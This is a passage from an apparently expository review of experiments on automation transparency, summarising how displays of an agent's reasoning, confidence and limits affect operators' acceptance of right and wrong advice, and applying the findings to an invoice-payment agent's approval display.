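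In a third project, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and some saw the reason with the age of the report, such as one hour. When participants had little information of their own about the new route, seeing the reason made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. Adding the age of the report made them more likely to accept bad recommendations again, apparently because they did not know how to interpret it. An hour-old report might be out of date or might still be the best information available.

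Participants in that experiment performed best when they saw the reason alone, but that was also when they reported the least trust in RoboLeader. A designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen one of the worse displays. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to hurt people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

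The invoice agent's status line shows several timestamps, including when somebody set the mode and when the payment service last confirmed it. The clerk might read "Confirmed 14:05:40" as the time a payment went through. A comprehension test could catch this misreading before it causes a mistake.

### When more information helped and when it did not

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments across safety-critical work and found 17 that met their criteria. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the benefit depended on the task:

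| Operator's task | Experiments | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better decisions, with no change in workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise an agent and intervene when necessary | 5 | Often better awareness and performance, with lower workload in several studies |
| Only monitor an agent | 6 | No clear pattern |

Only two of the 17 studies found a higher workload. In one, eye tracking showed that people spent longer looking at the fuller display. In the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text participants had to read. Twelve of the studies tested people who were not experts in the work, typically students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

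Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators are closer to real supervision. When information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported a lower workload. In a later experiment, an agent ran processes across the whole plant, and separate screens displayed its activities. Operators then detected fewer problems and carried out fewer checks. This agent also differed from the earlier automation, so the position of the information may not explain the whole result. The experiments still give a reason to put the invoice agent's limits next to the payments instead of on a settings page that would divide the clerk's attention.

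The review also describes an experiment on planning joint helicopter and drone missions, in which transparency improved people's answers to factual questions but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which shows how an overall gain can hide a lack of progress on errors. In 200 missions each, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the system had calculated its advice.

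| Average result | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, the fuller display led people to accept about four more pieces of correct advice but did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the system overall. For a clerk reviewing payments, this would mean refusing fewer valid payments but approving about as many wrong ones.

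The evidence conflicts on whether more information helps people reject an agent's wrong plans. Students in Mercado's study rejected far more wrong plans when they had more information. Those in the 2024 experiment did about equally well with more or less information, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong plans.

Telling people how confident the system was did not solve the problem. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half the students a confidence label on each piece of advice, and explained in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These students rejected only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident", compared with 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident". The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice but did not make them better at telling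 right advice from wrong.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from showing confidence on each trial, but found that explaining simple features of the system in the instructions substantially improved performance. A short lesson on the invoice agent's limits might therefore help the clerk more than adding another line to every prompt, though only a test with the clerk's own display could show this.

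Faster decisions are hard to interpret. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more information cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and slightly reduced workload. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people with more information decided faster but also checked the automation less often. Skipping unnecessary checks saves time, but the clerk could also save time by skipping a necessary one, such as phoning suppliers about new account numbers.

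A better display also does not make up for a lack of time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared people who had 25 seconds to decide with people who had 12. More information improved accuracy but did not remove the harm done by the shorter deadline. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Operators at work may therefore skip information that helps people in a laboratory.

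In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since a benefit in some tasks and harm in others could produce the same result. Van de Merwe's later dissertation on avoiding ship collisions, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects of transparency on awareness and performance but not on workload.

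### How much carries over to authority

Most of these experiments displayed an agent's reasoning, not its authority, so their results only partly apply here. In the studies of proposals, including IMPACT, nothing happened until the participant chose. The invoice agent's large payments also wait for a person's decision, so evidence about reasons and uncertainty may help in designing their approval prompts. But explanations in prompts can't help with payments made without a prompt, such as those between €500 and €2,000 that the clerk overlooked.

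The studies of supervision and monitoring are a closer match because the agent acts without waiting, but even their questions were usually about what the agent was doing and why. Bhaskara adds that the five early studies did not directly test whether transparency gave operators a more accurate understanding of how the system works. Better decisions are indirect evidence of such understanding, because people can also decide well by following a simple cue.

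A direct experiment would randomly assign operators to the current display or to one that also shows the agent's limits and who makes each decision. Both groups would answer the same prediction questions and work through the same simulated shift, with errors planted in payments the agent makes alone. If the group with the new display predicted better but didn't find more of the errors, the display would have improved their knowledge without changing what they checked.

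Such an experiment needs more than 12 people. Suppose the new display raises accuracy from 85% to 95%, each person answers ten questions, and ρ is again 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor would need about 51 people per display. A test with a dozen operators can still reveal that a label misleads several of them, which is a good reason to change the label before running the larger study.
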